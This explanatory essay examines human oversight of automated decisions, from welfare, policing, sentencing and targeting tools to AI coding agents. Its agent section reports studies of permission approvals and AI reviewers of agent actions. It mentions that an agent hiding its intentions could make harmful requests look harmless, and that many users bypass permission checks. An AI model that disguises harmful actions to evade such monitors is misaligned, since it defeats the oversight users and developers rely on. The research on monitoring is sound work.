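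Spain's Interior Ministry replied that such a count gives a distorted picture, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. It said that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were later killed. It also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%, although a comparison over time can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in policing.

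According to an article in the AI Incident Database, ministry sources also dismissed the Eticas audit because it drew on only 31 interviews, when police had made more than five million assessments. That is a fair objection to general conclusions about women's experiences, but the 95% figure does not come from those interviews.

The killings show that scores can be badly wrong, but they don't show how many wrong scores officers catch. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what happened to women whose scores officers raised. Even then, some justified overrides could look unnecessary because the extra protection may have prevented an attack.

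Some errors occur before there is a score to override. One woman repeatedly received low scores because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her score rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. An officer who doubted the low score might have helped her, but a better interview would have helped too.

### Job seekers in Poland and suspects in Durham

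Polish job centres recorded even fewer overrides. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined which kinds of help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Counsellors could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

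A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could also have changed it by recording an answer differently, which would not have counted as an override, so the official rate may understate counsellors' influence. The low rate does not measure how accurate the profiles were. Under the rules, the software only proposed a profile and the counsellor made the final decision. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had wrongly used a regulation instead of a statute to set the rules for collecting the data. The government abolished profiling the following year.

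The public evidence is thinner for the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, England, used to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers used the result to help decide whether to charge someone or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme. Durham's police described the forecast as advice and left the decision to officers, but EDPS reports that officers frequently followed it. "Frequently" could mean 60% of cases or 98%, and officers would have made some of the same decisions without the tool. EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the decisions are automated and apply effective oversight accordingly.

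### Judges who depart from the score

American judges override risk scores much more often, so researchers can study whether their overrides are any good. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined Virginia, where courts began using a risk score statewide in 2002 to help sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

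One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. If the aim is to prevent crime, these overrides made the decisions worse. But if the decision should also reflect blame, they may have been right, because a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old, and a risk score doesn't measure that.

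An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how much more often judges agree with a risk score's recommendation when they see it. Researchers randomly determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. In a 2025 paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases. The judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signed promise differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in about 24% when the judge did.

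The judge's decisions agreed with the tool's recommendation 76% of the time when the judge saw it and about 70% of the time when the judge did not. Without the comparison group, the 76% might have looked like deference. Seeing the recommendation added only about 6 percentage points of agreement and did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone generally did worse than the judge, so the judge's departures from it were not simply mistakes.

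In a 2023 study of bail decisions in a large American city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average for the whole court would have hidden.

In any bail study, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers had to estimate this statistically, so their accuracy figures are less certain than their counts of how often judges disagreed with the tool.

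### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to unnamed intelligence officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune (2024) covered the report but could not verify the officers' accounts.

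One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" in an extract published in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). He said Israeli officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. A person still approved each strike, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses that these were not fully autonomous weapons.

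On this account, checking that a target was male could clear women marked by mistake, but not men whom the system had mistaken for militants. If the 90% figure applied to the full list of 37,000, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. More time for the check would have made no difference unless the officers also looked at the intelligence behind the mark.

The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The military's directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures call for an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians.

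The military and the officers contradict each other about what the software did. Both could be partly right about human review, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they say happened. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, which sources they opened and how many targets they rejected would help establish how closely practice followed the rules.

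### When agents ask for approval

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. It may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, whereas a benefits system produces one output per claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving each action becomes impossible for people as agents take on longer and more complex work, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of an action.

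Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent pursues her own goal while checking a fast stream of plans and commands. As requests pile up, she approves them with less attention. She also does less of the underlying work, so she becomes less able to judge it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, they may reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are easy to approve without thinking.

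Much of this follows from older research on automation, but the paper is a position paper and does not test the whole sequence. The evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, and the training loop is possible but has not been measured. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. There are some signs of adaptation, however. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual.

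Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though they may do so because they prefer another approach. Most individual commands are probably harmless, and, as with the benefits offices, the approval rate does not show how many dangerous ones get through.

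Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

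| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or about 5%. Adding their review to the checker would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Estimating the improvement from the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% would have given a figure more than twice as large.

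The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful. They might also have paid more attention if the checker had sent them only a few doubtful requests. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the checker would block a harmless one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can work without interruption.

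Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with the experiment, because someone making one deliberate check may be much more alert than someone answering their fiftieth routine request.

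### How many actions one person can review

The number of full-time reviewers that an organisation needs is:

**actions per hour × share that needs approval × minutes per review ÷ 60**

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it cannot freely reach other files or the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have required a person's approval under the manual setting. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

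Suppose an organisation runs 20 agents that each take 100 actions an hour, and that a careful review takes two minutes:

| What a person reviews | Reviews per hour | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 67 |
| Actions that leave the sandbox (7.2%) | 144 | 4.8 |
| Cases in which the agent stops after the AI reviewer refuses (0.03%) | 0.6 | 0.02 |

A single reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour. If the agents wait for her, they can take about 417 actions an hour, roughly a fifth of what they could otherwise do. To keep up with all 144 requests an hour, she would have to decide each one in 25 seconds. Managers who bought the agents to save time will be tempted to have her work at that pace, or to let users switch off the requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

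When an AI reviewer screens actions first, a person has plenty of time for the few cases that remain, but she never sees the dangerous actions that the AI wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests, the AI reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions in harmful ways. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

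OpenAI's AI reviewer stopped about nine in ten of the dangers planted to test it, while Anthropic's human testers stopped fewer than one in seven of theirs. The products and tests differ, so these catch rates are not directly comparable. Judged by override rates alone, the AI reviewer would look less attentive than Claude Code's users, because it approves about 99% of real requests and they approve 97%.

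## Responsibility, explanation and other reasons for a human decision-maker

If an automated checker stops more dangerous commands than a person does, catching errors is a poor reason to keep the person. But people may also want a human decision-maker who can explain a refusal, listen to an objection or take the blame. A reviewer who is bad at finding errors may still be able to do some of this.

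### Nine roles for a person

Lawmakers often require human involvement without stating its purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine possible roles for the human, and one person can fill several at once. The paper specifies what the person needs for three of them. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, giving reasons requires insight into the decision but no power over it, and absorbing liability may require only being present. The other requirements in the table follow from the paper's descriptions of the roles.

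| Role | What the person needs | Can a rubber stamp fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors and bias | Power to change the result, and enough knowledge to see what is wrong | No |
| Taking over when the system breaks down | Skill, control and time to react | No |
| Giving reasons | Insight into how the decision came about | Only by making up reasons afterwards |
| Protecting dignity | Attention to the individual, or on some views simply being human | Disputed |
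| Bearing responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time | Only as a scapegoat |
| Standing in as proof that someone has done something | Presence | Yes |
| Slowing the process | Time spent on each case | A little |
| Keeping a job in existence | Presence | Yes |
| Linking people to the system | Ability to explain and translate | No, though the person needs no power over the outcome |

A rubber stamp does best at the roles that serve the organisation or its employees, and worst at those that protect the person affected.

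Correction includes adjusting a decision that is right for most people but wrong for a particular person. For example, software might estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions has to change that estimate.

Michigan's unemployment agency had no human decision-maker for many of its cases. Its MIDAS software issued fraud accusations, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of the accused never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of people who did not reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught. Human review was not working well either if 44% of the reviewed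 accusations were wrong.

An employee who can't change a refusal can still tell the claimant which income figure caused it, so that the claimant can dispute the figure. If the employee doesn't know why the software refused the claim, she can only guess. People may accept her explanation anyway. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. Involving a person may therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it better justified.

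The delay that human review adds can also be useful. If a person had to approve every trade, high-frequency trading would lose much of its advantage, even if that person approved everything. The effect depends on how long each approval takes, and Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds per denial, can't have slowed the process much.

Professionals who want to protect their jobs may argue that they are needed to catch errors. They may be right, but Crootof and colleagues warn that confusing job protection with error correction keeps lawmakers from considering alternatives, such as requiring better software. If drivers stayed in automated trucks only to keep their jobs and caused more crashes as a result, other road users would be harmed.

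### Being part of a decision or able to correct it

Baum and Laux call the role of a human in the loop constitutive, because the process can't produce a decision without her. They call the role of a human on the loop corrective. These terms describe the human's causal role, not the decision's legal validity, so even a thoughtless click on "approve" is constitutive.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight is a corrective role. An overseer monitors a process and steps in when necessary, which is difficult for someone who is a step in that process. A caseworker who approves 60 claims an hour and must also notice when approvals are going wrong is partly checking her own work. If one person must do both, they suggest that someone outside the daily work look for patterns across many decisions.

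A human who can correct or override the system is enough for fixing errors or taking over in a breakdown. But people who appeal to dignity or personal responsibility usually want a person to make the decision. Giving someone a constitutive role, where the decision takes effect only when they act, doesn't guarantee this, because that act may be no more than a click to approve the system's output.

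### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes a person takes the blame for an outcome she could barely influence. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an early article on the idea, gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The trouble began about three and a half hours into the flight, while the aircraft was cruising on autopilot, according to Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017).

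Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled, and he kept pulling back instead of lowering the nose.

The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to notice. The control sticks gave no physical feedback, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. Once the wings met the air at an extreme angle, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

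French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the pilots' training and responses, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. The certification rules also left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed, because an autopilot that hands over control as designed counts as having worked correctly.

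The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and they suddenly had to fly one by hand while many alarms were going off. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, so it can't show how common misplaced blame is. Misplaced blame isn't inevitable, either. When Therac-25 machines gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it.

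The operator may also deserve part of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

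A benefits agency could put its caseworkers in a similar position. The caseworker described earlier has one minute per claim and therefore catches only 12% of the software's errors. If the software gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, she signs 440 of those wrong decisions, although the manager who set the pace did more than she did to cause them.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Ten of the 41 concern American risk-assessment tools that he chose because they were controversial, so these counts aren't representative of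 laws worldwide.

He finds that none of the three approaches offers reliable protection. A restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't cover the many high-stakes tools that already have an official at the end of the process, and an agency can avoid the restriction by adding an official. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

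Policies that require meaningful review generally call for reviewers to understand the system, weigh all the relevant information and be free to override the system. Green replies that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

If human review doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look safe. An agency can praise its software for being more objective than people, then answer critics by pointing to the people who check it. Austria's employment service did this with an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. It advertised the algorithm's precision but also called it merely a "second opinion".

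Human review can also shift blame away from the people who chose the tool. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because the chief and the vendors put such a system into use.

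He also finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling, which lets judges consider a risk score but forbids them to let it determine the sentence. He argues that scores are useless if they never change a sentence, and that the safeguard has failed if they sometimes do. This is slightly oversimplified, because a score could tip a close sentencing decision without determining it alone, as a reference letter can in hiring, though a judge may not be able to tell whether the score had that effect.

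People can sometimes correct an algorithm's errors, so the claim that they can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and a tenth of the judges in the bail study described earlier did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that nobody should assume review works until someone has measured it, and most of Green's argument depends only on that claim.

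It is harder to test whether oversight policies legitimise bad tools, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have abandoned without the promise of human review. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar accusation, comparing careless use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They propose surveying and observing the people the phrase describes to find out how often those people intervene and what difference it makes.

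### Proof before adoption

Before an agency could use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require the agency to justify the tool in a written report, show that any human review works, and win public approval.

He would ban some uses, including police face recognition, however accurate the tool became. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. A tool is trustworthy if rigorous, open tests show that it is accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

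| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Comparing a claimant's income with a fixed limit takes little discretion, so a well-tested tool could do it almost alone. Deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an exceptional payment takes much more discretion.

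If staff and software are to work together, the agency would have to test the combination, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would keep monitoring after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green's model for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments.

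The proposal requires proof for the algorithm but treats human decisions as the default. In the earlier example, caseworkers wrongly refused 350 households a year and the software 200, so two years of tests and hearings would leave 300 more households wrongly refused than immediate adoption would. Green points out that an agency can improve the existing process in other ways. The agency also couldn't know that the software was better without testing it. Still, a fair test would measure the caseworkers' errors as well, and let the agency adopt the software sooner if those were worse.

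Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also doubts the wisdom of relying on one designated reviewer, but puts more weight on working relationships. She argues that staff learn to recognise errors by discussing cases with colleagues and developers, and that a confident AI may discourage them from asking anyone. The idea is plausible, but her essay doesn't test it.

### A right to a less accurate decision

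A right to a human decision is harder to defend when the human makes more mistakes than the machine. Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats her as an object, however good the result. In the weaker version, the human matters because of what they do, such as considering her circumstances or letting her contest the decision.

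The weaker version fails if the human does none of these things. Comparing error rates cannot refute the stronger version, but its defenders have to explain why a claimant should run a higher risk of losing her rent money for a form of respect she may not value.

It matters who chooses the human decision-maker and who suffers from the errors. If the agency must send all 10,000 claims to caseworkers, 150 more households are wrongly refused than if the software decides. If claimants may choose, and a representative tenth of them ask for a caseworker, only about 15 more households are wrongly refused, all of them among those who asked. An adult can reasonably accept that risk for herself, but a passenger who prefers a human driver can't accept a higher risk on behalf of pedestrians.

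Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he thinks justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. Some decisions raise no issue of dignity. Crootof and colleagues give the example of whether to shoot down an incoming missile, which has no right to a human decision.

### Appeal after the fact

An agency could also let the software decide and bring in a person only when someone objects. In one respect, this serves dignity better than prior human approval, because the claimant can explain to a person what the file doesn't show. The person who hears the appeal also has a specific objection to answer.

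Green objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know how to appeal or can't afford to, and the remedy may come late. People in Michigan who had never seen the accusations against them could hardly contest them.

Appeals can still correct more errors than prior review if enough people use them. Let a be the share of wrongly refused claimants who appeal, s the share of those appeals that succeed, and c the catch rate of prior review. Appeals correct more wrongful refusals if:

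**a × s > c**

If human review catches 30% of wrongful refusals and 80% of appeals against such refusals succeed, at least 37.5% of wrongly refused claimants would have to appeal for appeals to correct as many. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, appeals would correct 4% of wrongful refusals.

The timing of human review also matters. In Baum and Laux's proposed scheme, a person can change an individual decision until it takes effect, whereas a later periodic audit only improves future decisions. If the agency keeps paying a claimant until it has heard her appeal, the appeal protects her much as prior approval would. If it stops the money at once, she could lose her flat while she waits, and a successful appeal could restore only the payments.

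When an agency can reverse a decision, an easy appeal that suspends it can serve dignity and accountability better than approval by a reviewer who has a minute per file. Appeals work less well for claimants who are too ill, frightened or busy to object.

### Judgements that someone must answer for

The best defence of human decision-makers is that they can be held responsible for their decisions, which doesn't depend on how accurate they are. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, such as the wage on a payslip. Questions such as how much blame a defendant deserves, or whether a neglectful parent should get another chance, have no such answer, so someone has to take a position, explain it to the person affected and defend it before a court or the public. Software can produce reasons, but nobody can remove it from office or make it face the people its decisions have wronged. Even Elish,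 who criticises blaming operators, considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add an argument about equality. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, the rule of law requires anyone who dispenses justice to be subject to the laws they apply. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant herself. A program would fail this condition even if it predicted reoffending perfectly, because it could never be a defendant.

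This is a strong reason to have people decide on sentencing, taking children into care and perhaps killing in war, but a weak reason to have a person work out a housing payment from a fixed formula. Someone should answer for the formula, but that can be the minister or manager who adopted it.

The argument from responsibility also gives a stronger objection to rubber-stamping than any count of errors does. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the patient's file may do no harm if the software was right, but she can't answer for the decision because she has no reasons of her own to give. A legislature that wants a person to answer for such judgements would have to give that person time to consider each case and require her to give reasons she is prepared to defend. It would have no grounds to promise that she will also make fewer mistakes than the software.

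## Ways to make review catch more errors

A reviewer may approve a wrong output because she saw the software's answer first, stopped looking for rare mistakes, ran out of time or feared blame for overriding the software. These causes need different remedies. Researchers have tested some remedies in experiments, with mixed results. Others are supported mainly by sensible reasoning.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

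Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can accept the system's answer. It is meant for reviewers who would otherwise let that answer shape how they read the evidence.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) analysed data from 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Three "forcing" designs delayed the AI's suggestion. One hid it until the participant asked for it, another made the participant answer first, and the third imposed a 30-second wait. The comparison designs either showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in one case adding a confidence figure, or offered no AI.

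| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled participants' accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, while keeping the AI's overall benefit. But it undid less than half of the harm from the AI's errors, since people without AI got 49% of those meals right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

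Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, the more people liked using a system, the worse they tended to do when its AI was wrong, so an agency shouldn't choose a design by asking staff what they prefer.

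Other tests found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Requiring a first judgement also didn't help in the heart-sound trial. In a study without AI, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) found that a debiasing exercise did not improve physicians' diagnoses, although the physicians believed it worked.

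Cognitive forcing therefore seems worth testing, but not worth adopting without evidence that it works. It probably depends on reviewers being able to reach a good answer alone and being willing to defend it. It can also take a lot of time. A caseworker who has to decide each claim before she sees the software's answer needs the full five minutes per claim, so the software saves her almost no time.

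### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are meant to show reviewers how the system reached its answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task. A benefits system could meet that condition by highlighting the line of the payslip where it read the wage. A paragraph about how closely the household resembles others the agency refused would give the caseworker nothing to check.

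Bad explanations can make reviewers less accurate. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. This fits the fact-checking experiment described earlier, in which a wrong verdict did significant damage only when it came with reasoning or a confidence score.

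An agency could give reviewers only part of the explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions when 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and when 210 people corrected short texts. *AI Watchdog* notes that partial solutions have done better than no explanation, but not as well as complete ones. An agency could also leave out the verdict. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a biased AI's recommendations swayed people's decisions, but their decisions stayed unbiased when they saw descriptive flags instead.

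A confidence score should help reviewers see which decisions to check more closely, but adding one to the explanation made no significant difference in the meal experiment. The wording of the score may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute presented the same kind of information as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error, and found that emphasising the risk worked better. "Wrong in 1 claim out of 20" may therefore make a caseworker more careful than "95% accurate". Neither wording helps her tell which claims need closer checking unless the figure shows a higher risk of error for the claims the software gets wrong.

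### A traffic light based on other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, tested a warning that varied from case to case. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open.

The trial involved 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a coloured light rating each recommendation, along with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to lower unrealistic expectations.

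To produce the rating, three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the results. According to the trial's registration, the light worked as follows:

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
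| Green | 100% |

A general safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If that is an average over all six cases, and the nudge made no difference on the three with sound recommendations, the gain on the other three, where the recommendations were flawed, was about 15 points.

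This is the most encouraging result for a remedy that leaves the recommendation in view, and it comes from trained professionals. But the interval includes gains too small to matter much. The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so nobody can tell whether the accuracy figure or the light caused the gain. The published summary reports reasoning scores but not the share of errors that physicians caught or the number of sound recommendations they rejected.

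The light's task was also fairly easy, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and capable models may readily spot a mistake inserted into a good answer. Similar models are more likely to share a model's own mistakes, and one of the three raters was the same model that gave the advice. If all three gave a wrong answer high confidence ratings, the light would turn green and give physicians another reason to accept it.

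### Planted errors with feedback

Reviewers who almost never find a mistake become less willing to object. Airports deal with this through Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable times. The screener learns immediately whether she caught it. The EDPS suggests similar simulated anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no figures on how much they improve detection.

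Suppose the benefits agency's software gets only 1% of 10,000 claims wrong. Adding 400 invented claims with planted errors would raise the share of wrong outputs from 1% to almost 5%. Reviewing the 400 invented claims would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. The agency would also have to make sure that no invented claim led to a real payment or letter.

Laboratory work on rare targets suggests that planted errors will work partly by making caseworkers more suspicious, so they would catch more errors but also change more correct outputs. They should therefore also get feedback when they change a correct output. The planted errors need to resemble the software's own mistakes, because caseworkers who practise only on swapped digits will learn to look for those instead of the errors the software makes.

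Showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training takes fewer resources. The EDPS recommends this training and cites an experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which it reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission.

### A second reader

A second reviewer can catch a mistake the first one missed, as long as she reaches her own view. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which she sees and confirms the first decision, from a parallel one, in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided. A parallel check keeps one reviewer's decision from influencing the other's, just as hiding the software's answer keeps it from influencing a reviewer.

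The agency must also decide what happens when the two disagree. Take two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, and suppose that they judge independently. With 500 errors in 10,000 claims:

| Rule for changing an output | Errors missed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 350 | 190 | 540 |
| Either of two reviewers can change it | 245 | 376 | 621 |
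| Both must agree to change it | 455 | 4 | 459 |

Allowing either reviewer to change the output catches the most errors but leaves the most mistakes in total. Requiring both to agree catches only 9% of the software's errors, but it is the only arrangement here that leaves fewer mistakes than the 500 the software made. Which rule is better depends on how much worse a missed error is than one the reviewers add. In practice the two reviewers won't be fully independent, which would bring both totals closer to the 540 mistakes left with a single reviewer. Under either rule, the agency pays for twice as many reviews.

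Adding a second reviewer can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring system, they identified a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

### More time and less fear of overriding

Limiting caseloads helps reviewers who would find the error if they had time to look, but it means hiring more people or reviewing fewer claims.

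In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake they expected the AI to make. The workshops produced twelve considerations for designing review screens, but Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any of them helps people catch more errors.

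Extra time does little to improve review if managers reward speed. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

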